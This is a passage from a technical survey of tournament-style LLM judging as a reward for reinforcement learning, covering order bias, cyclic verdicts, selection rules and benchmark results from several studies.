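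Close decisions are common in training, where all the outputs come from the same policy. Chang and colleagues took groups of eight images from one generator, kept seven, and filled the last place with other images from the same generator that lost to all seven. Changing the loser changed the pick among the other seven in 44% of groups, compared with 26% when they used copies of a single loser. The effect also occurs with text. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose among three written answers to a question about a picture, the corresponding difference was 36 points.

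The usual remedy for position effects is to show the whole list in several orders and average the results. This left an excess of 26.3 points with Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.7 with the 32-billion-parameter version. Averaging evens out the positions, but the worse image is still in every message and can affect how the judge weighs the others. Correcting for the judge's preference for particular image numbers didn't help much, and neither did blocking the model's attention between images. Replacing the other images with noise stopped the judge from switching between the good images, but the judge then picked the worse image about a quarter of the time.

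If the message comparing A with B contains only those two images, D can't affect the verdict. The small excess that remains in the last column comes almost entirely from added images that won outright. Pointwise judging also keeps other candidates from affecting a verdict, but they still can in a tournament where the judge reads four drafts at a time, as in one of Yang and colleagues' versions.

It is unclear whether the strongest commercial judges share this weakness. Chang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the worse images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B, three for each of 120 prompts. At least one of the three images changed Claude's pick for 15.8% of prompts, but asking the same question again changed it for 18.3%. The images that affected Qwen therefore had no detectable effect on Claude, though Claude's own variation was large enough to hide a small one.

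### How often judges produce cycles

If a judge decided every match by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic. Most judges produce far fewer cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the answers of three models to the same instructions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. The table also includes the rates from the studies of order bias.

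| Study | Outputs | Judge | Cyclic triples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Answers to instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers to instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | Llama-4 | 12.2 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3 |
| Gupta and Kumar | Summaries, judged on coherence | Four judges | 0.8–4.1 |
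| Guan and Du | Solutions to problems | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.5–6.8 |
| Guan and Du | Solutions to problems | GPT-5-mini | 4.3–10.8 |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of equal length | Four judges | 0–1.7 |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | 80 responses, all pairs | JEV | 0.8 |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Zarei and colleagues, for example, counted a triple only if all three verdicts survived a swap, which left as few as 117 of 800 triples for some judges. Their low rate shows that verdicts that survive a swap rarely conflict with each other, but it doesn't show that the judges could rank most triples.

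Even a low rate of cyclic triples can affect many documents, because the eight outputs for each document contain 56 triples. With the most consistent judge in Gupta and Kumar's study, only 0.8% of triples were cyclic, but a third of the documents had at least one cycle. Across all judges and criteria, the share of documents with a cycle ranged from 33 to 67%. The cycles were unevenly spread. For one document, Mistral-Small produced 17 cycles, more than the average of 14 that coin tosses would produce.

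Weak judges and close outputs both lead to more cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate rose from 4.0% when the three models clearly differed in quality to 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was close to the rate expected from coin tosses in both cases, and the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and also concludes that weaker judges produce more cycles.

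Order bias causes some of these cycles. If a judge favours whichever output comes first, three equal outputs form a cycle when A is shown before B, B before C and C before A. Averaging verdicts over both orders cut GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44% compared with a random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because its averages were often near 50%. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders, possibly because the judge weighed different criteria in different pairs.

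Xu and colleagues found that changes to the prompt had mixed effects. A checklist slightly reduced cycles. Reasoning before the verdict reduced order bias but led to more cycles, and allowing ties increased both. The last result conflicts with Zarei and colleagues' success with an "equal" option, although they used newer judges and combined the option with reflection. Developers would have to test such changes on the judge they use.

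Gupta and Kumar also tried removing all cycles by reversing as few results as possible. This didn't consistently bring the overall ranking of the eight summarising systems closer to the human one. For each judge, the best and worst of five ranking methods differed by at most one swapped pair of systems. But the overall ranking combined results from all the documents, which hides the effect of a cycle on any one document, and a training step has to use each group's results as they are.

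Guan and Du's all-pairs test shows how much accuracy a knockout can lose when verdicts are imperfect. GPT-5.2 produced eight answers to each of 300 chess problems that asked for a legal move, and five copies of GPT-5-mini, each with its own criterion, voted on all 28 pairs. The answer with the most wins was correct for 75.7% of problems, while the winner of a knockout was correct for 70%. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 80%. Most of the knockout's losses could have occurred without a cycle. The vote favoured a correct answer over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, so a single correct answer among eight would win the three matches it needs about 68% of the time. In a round robin, it can lose a match and still finish first.

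### The covering rule

When each message shows the judge only two images, adding an output doesn't change the existing results. But if those results contain a cycle, the new output's matches can still change which candidate has the most wins. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3, so each has one win. Chang and colleagues break such ties by adding up each candidate's margins against the others in the tie. A gets −2.5, B gets +2.5 and C gets 0, so B wins.

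Now D joins, loses to A and B, and beats C. A and B have two wins each, and A wins the tiebreak because it beat B. Adding D has therefore changed the winner from B to A, though D did not win the tournament and no earlier result changed.

The covering rule prevents this. One output covers another if it beats that output and also beats everything that output beats. In the example, B covers D, because B beats D and also beats C, the only output D beats. The rule works in three steps:

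1. Remove every covered output, and repeat until none of the remaining outputs is covered.
2. Count the wins among the outputs that remain, with half a point for a tie.
3. If several share the top score, add up their margins against each other. If they are still tied, take the one listed first.

D drops out in the first step, and B wins as before. Chang and colleagues call the full method Swap-Pair. It presents each pair to the judge in both orders, sums the log-odds and selects a winner with this rule.

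Adding a covered output provably never changes the winner, as long as the results among the other outputs stay the same. The proof relies on covering being transitive. If B covers D and D covers E, then B also covers E, so E is still removed after D is gone. The order in which the program removes covered outputs therefore doesn't affect which ones remain, and it can remove the newcomer first, which leaves the original group. Listing the outputs in a different order doesn't change the winner either, unless both the wins and the margins are tied, which never happened in 384 groups.

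Many other methods lack this guarantee. Chang and colleagues checked 13,500 possible sets of results for three outputs and a fourth that loses every match. Adding the fourth changed the winner of a knockout in 18% of them, because it changed the bracket. When Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to the judge's probabilities decided the winner, adding the fourth changed it in 20%, because some outputs beat the fourth more convincingly than others. On real images, the winner changed in 0% of cases for the knockout and 2 to 4% for the fitted strengths.

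The guarantee does not apply to a newcomer that beats the current winner and that no other output covers. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. If D beats A but loses to B and C, no output beats both D and A, so D is uncovered. B covers C, which leaves A, B and D in a cycle, and the margins may then favour B or D. No rule can count D's win over A and also ignore D. In a cycle of three, no output is covered, so the rule has to choose by margins, whereas a minimax winner would be a mixture of the three.

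The rule also applies only to selection. Swap-Pair trains on the plain Copeland score, so a new output that beats some rivals but not others can change the relative gaps between those rivals' rewards, even if the new output is covered.

In practice, the choice of rule seldom affects which image wins. One image beat all seven others in 95.7% of 256 groups, and any sensible rule would select such an image. The program can also stop early when it finds one, because an image that beats every rival in both-order matches covers them all, and 14 messages are enough to confirm this. With early stopping, selection took an average of 24.3 messages per group instead of 56, including one listwise message to suggest a likely winner. Training still needs all 56 because every output needs a score.

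### Stability and the quality of the pick

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B to pick one image out of several, eight of which are in the table. "Exchange" is the excess, described above, from replacing one losing image with another. "Reorder" is the share of groups in which listing the same images in a different order changed the pick.

The last two columns measure quality as a share of the possible gain, where 0% is as good as a random pick and 100% is the best image in the group. The researchers graded picks from groups of eight using HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. The human ratings come from a public benchmark with nine images per group.

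| Method | Messages for eight images | Exchange (points) | Reorder (%) | Gain by HPSv2.1 (%) | Gain by human ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each image rated alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| One listwise message | 1 | 17.6 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 27.6 |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Knockout, one order | 7 | 0 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 29.8 |
| Three repeated knockouts, one order | 21 | 0 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 30.4 |
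| Round robin, one order | 28 | 0 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Round robin, two orders with votes | 56 | 0 | 15.6 | 56.1 | 35.1 |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0 | 0 | 64.2 | 38.0 |

Stability is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of a judge's picks. Rating each image alone is perfectly stable but produces the lowest HPSv2.1 gain. Averaged listwise judging is sensitive to both changes, yet it picks better images than any one-order tournament.

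The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same 56 messages. Summing the log-odds instead of counting votes, and then applying Swap-Pair's selection rule, raised the HPSv2.1 gain by 8.1 points. Most of this improvement came from deciding the matches that the votes had left tied, and very little came from the covering rule. Using the summed log-odds to choose the image with the most wins in the whole group, without removing covered images, reached 62.7%.

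Swap-Pair leads averaged listwise judging by 6.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 12.0), but it is slower. The full set of pairs took 4.9 seconds per group, against 1.7 for eight listwise messages, though early stopping would cut the 4.9 to an estimated 2.3. Ratings took about half a second. Repeating them would add little, because each rating is already an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, and the same question would give nearly the same answer.

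### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always picks the first output can look perfectly consistent. If the program always shows the lower-numbered output first, output 1 beats all the others, output 2 beats all but output 1, and so on. The results form a complete ranking with no cycles, but the ranking depends on the numbering, not on quality. Swapping the order would expose this judge, but not one that always prefers the longer or more assertive output, as the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested often did.

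In a less extreme case from Gupta and Kumar's results, only 4.1% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic when it judged summaries on coherence. But its ranking of the eight systems was almost unrelated to the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.07). GPT-4o-mini, with 1.4% cyclic triples, reached a tau of 0.71.

Likewise, the summed log-odds on MJ-Bench give the same winner whichever image comes first, but that winner is wrong in about 30% of pairs. Chang and colleagues also checked how often each method picked the image that people had ranked highest out of three. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Swap-Pair did so 70.1% of the time, separate ratings 69.9% and a single listwise message 68.7%. The difference between Swap-Pair and ratings is well within the margin of error. Swap-Pair had a clearer advantage on pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point, where it agreed with the human order 4.8 percentage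 points more often than ratings did.

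## Absolute quality, which a win rate does not measure

Even if the judge ranks every group perfectly, win rates do not show how good a group is as a whole. Each match awards one point, which goes to the winner or is split evenly in a tie, so a round robin of N outputs awards N(N − 1)/2 points. An output's win rate is its points divided by N − 1. The N win rates therefore add up to N/2, and their average is exactly 1/2 whether the outputs are all excellent or all useless.

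The other conversions don't measure absolute quality either. The rank rewards of Zhang and colleagues and the rescaled strengths in *Reasoning Arena* both give the top output a 1, whatever its quality.

### The best of a bad group

If a judge ranks eight outputs without ties or cycles, the advantages are +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 for the top half, and the negatives of these for the bottom half. The update therefore reinforces four of the eight outputs, even if a careful reader would reject all of them.

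Scoring outputs individually doesn't stop GRPO from rewarding a bad output, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this problem for rewards where negative means failure. A failed output gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's average, which often happens early in training and on hard tasks, where most outputs fail. With rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −0.6, for example, the last output has an advantage of +1.73 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

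Unlike win rates, scores include absolute quality until the formula removes it. If all eight outputs in a group score below 2 out of 10, a program can skip the group, penalise every output or add the prompt to a list for human review. With only win rates, it can't distinguish this group from a good one.

For the same reason, the average reward can't show whether training is working. It stays at one half throughout training, whether the policy improves, stays the same or collapses. Developers need another measure of progress, such as a win rate against outputs saved from the start of training, which can rise because the opponent is fixed. This limitation matters less than it seems, because a rising score isn't reliable evidence of progress either. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the image generator's scores kept rising while its images got worse.

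Win rates are also not comparable across prompts. An output that wins 80% of its matches on a hard prompt may be worse than one that wins 20% on an easy prompt, so win rates can't identify the prompts on which the policy most needs training. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li et al., 2025), a method for training models to write long texts, uses individual scores to select prompts. Before training, the policy and four stronger models answer each prompt, and a judge scores every answer. The method discards prompts on which all the stronger models score poorly, then keeps those with the largest gap between the policy's score and the best stronger model's. After this selection, it uses comparisons for the reward.

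### When the missing level does no harm

A weak policy often improves by reinforcing the best of eight bad drafts. If the best draft cites one source and the others cite none, reinforcing it makes the policy more likely to cite sources, and the next group may contain a draft that cites two. This works when quality increases gradually and the features that make one bad output better than another also appear in good outputs.

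Zhou and colleagues give an example from mathematics. A quiz has ten questions, and the points for each depend on whether the previous answer was right. The task is to find how many final scores are possible. The correct answer is 27, and both attempts that the judge compared were wrong. The first was a guess of 41 with almost no reasoning. The second used small cases to conclude that n questions allow 2n scores, which gave 20. The judge preferred the second because it showed some reasoning and its answer was closer to 27.

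This verdict probably helps the policy, because trying small cases is a good habit, but even here the tournament rewards accident along with useful behaviour. The preferred attempt generalised too early. The 2n pattern holds for one, two and three questions but fails at four, which allow nine scores. Its answer of 20 is also no better for being close to the correct count of 27.

The danger is greater when the outputs share an unacceptable fault. For example, if all eight answers to a question about the safe dose of a drug give a dose that is too high, the judge may rank them by how clearly they explain it, and the policy then learns to give dangerous advice more convincingly. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, the update mainly moves probability from the badly explained wrong answers to the well explained ones, and it puts no overall pressure on the policy to stop giving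 wrong answers.

One safe answer in the group would change this, provided the judge ranked it first. If 20% of the policy's answers are safe, about 17% of groups of eight contain no safe answer. If only 5% are safe, 66% of groups of eight contain none, as do 44% of groups of sixteen. The problem is therefore worst on prompts where the policy almost always fails.

A simple response is to compare each reward with a fixed threshold instead of the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so a group of eight wrong answers gets eight penalties. The paper proves that, on average, these penalties make correct answers more likely. The average update is proportional to (1 − p)^(G − 1) times the gradient of p, where p is the policy's chance of answering correctly and G is the group size. The first factor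 is about 0.70 at p = 5% and G = 8, but the gradient is typically small when correct answers are rare, so a penalty is a weak substitute for an example of a good answer.

There is also evidence against fixed thresholds. In *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), replacing GRPO's group average with a fixed baseline of 0.5 significantly lowered performance on mathematics problems and made training unstable, with accuracy declining in the later stages. Subtracting the group average is therefore useful even when a program can check the answers. Non-verifiable tasks add another difficulty, because a judge has to decide which outputs pass the threshold.

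### Opponents that stay the same

An output's win rate can show its level if its opponents don't change with the policy. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to subjective tasks, such as writing stories and jokes, giving supportive advice and designing web pages. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers that range from poor to good, and rank them.
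2. During training, the judge compares each of the policy's outputs with every reference.
3. The output's reward is the share of the references it beats.

The outputs in a group no longer compete for a fixed number of points. All eight can lose every match or win every match, so the average reward can rise as the policy improves. Rewards are also roughly comparable across prompts if the references are of similar quality. The method clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

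According to the paper, the method is stable because its references don't change, which also makes rewards far less sensitive to occasional mistakes by the judge. The second claim depends on the number of references. With five references, one wrong verdict changes an output's reward by 1/5, compared with 1/7 in a round robin of eight outputs. But a wrong verdict in a round robin changes two outputs' rewards in opposite directions, while a wrong verdict against a reference changes only one.

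The number of matches also depends on the number of references. Each output is compared with every reference, so a group of eight with four references needs 32 matches, slightly more than the 28 of a round robin. A group of sixteen with seven references needs 112, while a round robin needs 120. Using fixed references therefore saves judging only when there are few references or the group is large. However, all the matches against references can run at once, and each can start as soon as its output is finished.

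If the developers use GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the level again. The level still helps with monitoring and selecting prompts, but it affects the update only at the extremes. When all eight outputs lose to every reference, their rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. In the dangerous-doses example, this improves on a round robin, as long as the references are safe and the judge recognises that the outputs are unsafe.

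### When the policy beats every reference

Learning also stops at the top of the scale, once all eight outputs beat every reference and all rewards are 1. Shortly before that point, the rewards can become mostly noise. If seven outputs beat all the references and the eighth loses one match because the judge made a mistake, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, regardless of how many references there are. A round robin never runs out of competitive opponents, because they improve with the policy.

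Lei and colleagues avoid the problem for a while by replacing the references as the policy improves. Before training, the initial policy and the four stronger models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) answer each prompt, and these answers become its references, sorted by the judge's scores. The policy starts against the weakest reference, which is about as good as its own initial answers. It gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the program moves to the next reference for that prompt, so prompts advance at different speeds.

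They trained three models that had already learned from examples of good writing, using about 1,500 prompts from each of two datasets. The table shows the average score on three writing benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After training with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 82.17 | 84.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 85.99 | 88.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 84.04 | 87.29 |

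With GRPO, the smaller Qwen model reached 84.51, almost the same as with PPO. These gains come from the whole method, including the selection of prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of changing references.

Changing the opponents brings back part of the original problem, because an average reward of one half may mean that the policy is stuck against weak references or matching strong ones. The number of references it has already beaten would be a better measure of progress, though an imperfect one, since a single mistaken verdict can move a prompt to the next reference and the program never moves it back. Once the policy beats the strongest reference, the program keeps using that reference, so the rewards for that prompt eventually stop varying.

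Lei and colleagues also halved the judging by showing each pair in only one order, with the policy's answer always second. They expected the judge to favour the first answer and wanted the policy to overcome that bias. A constant bias does less damage here than in a tournament within the group, because it affects all of the policy's answers to a prompt similarly and mainly makes the reference harder to beat. But a judge can also favour the second answer, as Guan and Du found when GPT-5-mini compared two solutions by GPT-5.2, and the references are then easier to beat than they should be.

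### Adding individual scores to match results

Developers can also keep the tournament and add a score for each output. TournO, a method from the company Haize Labs, combines small tournaments with individual scores and adjusts the balance between the two to reduce overfitting, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company, *Haize Labs*.

Combining comparisons with absolute scores makes sense because the two can fail in different ways. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone changed a judge's comparisons more than its scores, while scores often tie on outputs that a comparison can separate. If the reward uses both, a policy gains less by exploiting a weakness in one of them.

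Suppose A is the best written of four answers but contains a serious false claim. The judge picks A in every comparison, but detects the false claim when it scores the answers separately.

| Answer | Win rate | Score | Average of both | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +1.34 | +0.21 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | +0.45 | +1.33 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.45 | −0.07 |
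| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1.34 | −1.47 |

With equal weights, the policy mostly learns from B, but it still gets a slight push towards A. The push becomes negative once the score has more than about 53% of the weight. More weight on the score also reduces the influence of the comparisons, which separate B, C and D.

If all four answers contain the false claim and score 0.2, the scores don't affect the advantages. A mixed reward therefore helps when only some of the outputs in a group are unacceptable. If all of them are, the program has to use the scores before it computes advantages, for example by skipping any group whose best score is too low.

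How a program combines two rewards also matters. *RLMR* (2025) trains models for creative writing on a mixture of subjective quality and compliance with explicit constraints. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its method scored 7.93 for writing quality and had a win rate of 11.56% on a writing evaluation, compared with 7.13 and 6.40% for a weighted average with fixed coefficients. The subjective part of the reward comes from a scorer, not a tournament, but choosing the weights is the same problem for both.

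### Tournaments only where a check gives no signal

When a program can check part of the task, the check can measure absolute quality and the tournament can rank attempts that the check scores the same. *Reasoning Arena* does this for mathematics. If a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers, the check alone sets the reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the check gives no signal, so Zhou and colleagues hold a tournament in which the judge compares the reasoning in each attempt. All-wrong groups dominate early in training, and all-right groups become more common later.

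They trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Mistral. The judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters and sees the correct answer along with the two attempts. In one version of the method, the judge compares all 28 pairs of the eight attempts. In the other, a live tournament, it compares each newly finished attempt with only the best, median and worst of the earlier ones. The second attempt has one opponent, the third has two, and each of the remaining five has three, for a total of at most 18 comparisons.

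The average score below covers three years of a mathematics competition, a harder set of competition problems, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. The third column shows the average number of calls per group, including groups that need no judge.

| Reward | Judge calls per judged group | Judge calls per group overall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 0 | 0 | 46.3 |
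| Individual scores in every group | 8 | 8.0 | 47.3 |
| Check, with individual scores where it gives no signal | 8 | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Round robin in every group | 28 | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| Check, with a round robin where it gives no signal | 28 | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Check, with a live tournament where it gives no signal | 18 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Keeping the check raised the round robin's score by 1.9 points and cut its judge calls by more than half. So a reliable signal of correctness is worth keeping, even when the judge also sees the correct answer. The live tournament scored 0.4 points higher than the full round robin, but that difference is too small to show that three well-chosen opponents are better than seven, and the round robin scored higher in two of the three competition years.

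The live tournament beat the check alone by 7.6 points, and scoring attempts individually was enough to gain 5.0 of them. The remaining 2.6 may overstate the benefit of comparing attempts, because the judge could give only three scores: 1 for a completely correct attempt, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for an incorrect one. When every final answer in a group is wrong, a judge that follows these instructions gives most attempts a 0, so they tie. Scoring the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 10 would be a fairer baseline for the tournament.

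Training with tournaments also required generating fewer attempts. With only a check, the training system discarded any group of eight attempts that all had the same result and generated more until it had a full batch. It produced 908 attempts per training step, while the version with live tournaments produced 455. Training steps took 27% less time with live tournaments and 41% less with round robins. These figures don't account for the extra hardware needed to run the judge, which is far larger than the policy.

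The check protects absolute quality only in groups that contain both correct and wrong attempts. If all eight attempts are wrong, the tournament still gives the best one the top reward. With evenly spaced rewards, the advantage formula gives that attempt +1.53, while each correct attempt in an evenly split group gets +1. Likewise, the worst of eight correct attempts gets −1.53, a stronger penalty than a wrong attempt gets in the evenly split group. The good results suggest that this did little harm in mathematics, but it would be a serious flaw if the check tested for safety.

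### Keeping every failure below every success

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, limit how much a tournament can contribute. They train agents to fix software bugs, and a program runs tests on each repair. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the policy itself judges the attempts. It compares passing attempts only with other passing ones and failing attempts only with other failing ones, including the failures in mixed groups.

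The judge receives a condensed record of the actions in each attempt, without the policy's private reasoning, and a correct repair for reference. For two failures, it compares how close each agent got to the real bug, how good its evidence was and how sensible its edits were. For two successes, it favors efficiency and a low risk of breaking other code. It names a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. For eight attempts, a Swiss-style schedule reduces the 28 possible comparisons to 20.

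A program fits strengths to the results and converts them to a number qᵢ between −1 and +1. Attempts within half a standard deviation of the average get 0, which prevents small and doubtful differences from affecting the reward. The reward is then

Rᵢ = 1 + a₁qᵢ if the attempt passes the tests

Rᵢ = a₀qᵢ if it fails

A pass gets a reward of at least 1 − a₁ and a failure gets at most a₀, so every pass ranks above every failure if a₀ + a₁ is less than 1. In the main experiments, a₀ is 0.15 and a₁ is 0, so passes always get 1 and failures get between −0.15 and +0.15.

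This limit works across groups only because each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts, the best of eight failures has an advantage of at most 0.17, while a single pass among seven failures has an advantage of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the small differences among failures comparable in size to the difference between a pass and a failure, which would remove most of the protection.

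The rule preserves the order of passes and failures, but failures can still get positive advantages. In a group where every attempt fails, the better failures get them by design. Even in a group with one pass, the best failure can have an advantage of about +0.03. This is reasonable for software, because finding the right file is progress even if the repair doesn't work. If a failure means dangerous advice, the developers could set a₀ to 0 and rank only the acceptable outputs.

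Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested their agents on real bug reports from two benchmarks. The percentages are averages over three evaluation runs.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With rankings | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.11 | 8.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.33 | 8.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.67 | 8.56 |

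The gains are consistent but small, and the three runs measure variation in the evaluation, not between training runs. For the larger model on SWE-bench Verified, the 1.1-point gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7. A control experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. The model solved 30.9% of the tasks when random numbers within the same limits replaced the rankings, about the same as with tests alone.

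Ranking the failures was also more useful than ranking the successes. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 33.2% with only failures ranked, 32.0% with only successes ranked, and 33.1% with both. Ranking lengthened training by about 20%, but 270 steps with it gave a better result than 400 steps without it.

Using the policy as its own judge avoids running a separate model, but the policy's verdicts may change as it learns. Every ten training steps, the researchers had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the same pairs. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (where 1 is perfect), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and declined somewhat later in training. The tests limit the damage from such a decline, because no verdict can raise a failed repair above a successful one.

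## Comparisons guided by rubrics in text training

Software tests can limit the damage from a judge's mistakes, but nobody can run tests on a research report or a short story. Developers can still tell the judge what to look for by giving it a rubric. The criteria that the judge applies in a match can come from three places:

- Someone writes them before training, one list per prompt, and the judge uses the same list in every match. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five to seven items for each prompt. One prompt asked for a research methodology on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing, and one of its items, marked critical, asks for a justification of the chosen methods.
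- A model writes them for one particular pair after reading both outputs. If only one methodology explains how the researchers will choose households, sampling becomes a criterion. If both explain it equally well, it doesn't. The prompt that *EnGRICH* (2026) uses for this step asks for one to five decisive points and forbids naming a winner.
- A model adds them during training when it finds differences that the existing rubric misses. In the carbon dioxide example, one answer notes that the limewater reaction is specific to that gas. The original rubric gives no credit for this, so it could become a new criterion.

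According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a rubric written in advance should draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, weight them by importance, and consist of items that a judge can check one at a time without other information. Even a rubric that meets these criteria can't help a judge choose between two outputs in a match if both satisfy every item.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, compared human-written and model-written rubrics on RubricBench, a set of deliberately difficult answer pairs with human-written rubrics. The open model GPT-OSS-120B picked the better answer 83.1% of the time with the human rubrics. With rubrics it wrote itself from the prompt alone, it was right 59.0% of the time, not much better than the 55.2% with no rubric. Its own rubrics tended to list generic qualities such as clarity and completeness, which most answers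 share.

Sun and colleagues then had a model read pairs of answers that people had judged and list what made the better answer better. They collected these criteria in a bank and trained a small selector to choose six for each new prompt. Accuracy rose to 82.8%, although the selector had no access to the answers being compared. So a rubric fixed before the comparison can distinguish outputs of similar quality, provided its criteria came from comparing earlier outputs.

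### How Tournament-GRPO runs a tournament

Yang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, kept GPT-4o's rubrics fixed throughout training. For each group of eight drafts, the method works as follows:

1. The program shuffles the drafts and splits them into pairs or into groups of four.
2. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and the drafts, and picks one winner from each pair or two from each group of four. It gives no reasons.
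3. Each winner earns a point and goes on to the next round, where the program shuffles again. Tournaments of pairs end with one draft and tournaments of four end with two.
4. The program repeats the whole tournament up to eight times, then rescales the total points and adds the formatting point as described earlier.

With eight drafts, a knockout tournament of pairs takes 7 judge calls, and one with groups of four takes 3 (two in the first round and one in the final). A round robin that shows each pair once takes 28 calls, the same number as four repeats of the pairwise tournament, so pairs save calls only with three repeats or fewer. Groups of four still save calls with eight repeats, which take 24, but each message is about twice as long because it contains four drafts instead of two.

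The two formats also reward the top drafts differently. A single tournament of pairs awards 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, while a single tournament of fours awards 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If all the drafts are correctly formatted, the champion in the pairs format has an advantage of +2.02, and the two finalists in the fours format have +1.51 each. The fours format never separates the best two drafts within one tournament, but this matters less as the tournament is repeated.

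### What the tournament added

Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model introduced at the start as the policy and used a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge. They then tested the policy on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks that grades reports on readability, instruction following, comprehensiveness and insight.

| Reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
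|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.13 | – |
| One overall score per draft, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Round-robin win rates | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best setting at each stage | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The paper's method scores 55.09, which is 4.38 points above the strongest baseline, GDPO, at 50.71. The paper reports this gain as 4.52 points, but that is the difference from the round robin's score of 50.57.

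The difference in size is trivial, but GDPO, a variant of GRPO, uses individual scores. It normalises the parts of a reward separately before combining them, which keeps a criterion with small score differences from having too little influence on the total. After 1,100 steps it did as well as a full round robin with the same judge, so much of the weakness of individual scoring in this experiment came from how the program combined the scores. GDPO still needs many judge calls. The judge scores one criterion per message, so a group of eight with five to seven criteria takes 40 to 56 calls.

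The best tournament also had an advantage because Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and only one round robin, with a single training run for each. The ten settings averaged 51.8, about a point above GDPO, but four scored below GDPO. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so if all ten were equally good and differed only by luck, the best would be expected to score almost 5 points above their average. It scored 3.3 points above. The experiment is good evidence that tournaments beat ordinary GRPO on individual scores, but much weaker evidence about whether they beat GDPO or a round robin.

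### Why more repeats did not always help

Repeating a tournament should make the reward more accurate, because it averages out the luck of the draw. The sanitation prompt shows how much luck there can be. After two tournaments of pairs, the top draft had 3 of a possible 6 points. A champion earns 3 points per tournament, so two different drafts must have won, and each must have lost its first match in the other tournament. A judge with a consistent ranking would have picked the same champion both times, whatever the draw. The judge's verdicts must therefore have contained a cycle or changed between tournaments, for instance because the drafts were shown in a different order.

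With this much noise, one would expect scores to climb steadily as the repeats increase. They don't:

| Repeats | Pairs: judge calls | Pairs: 600 steps | Pairs: 1,100 steps | Fours: judge calls | Fours: 600 steps | Fours: 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
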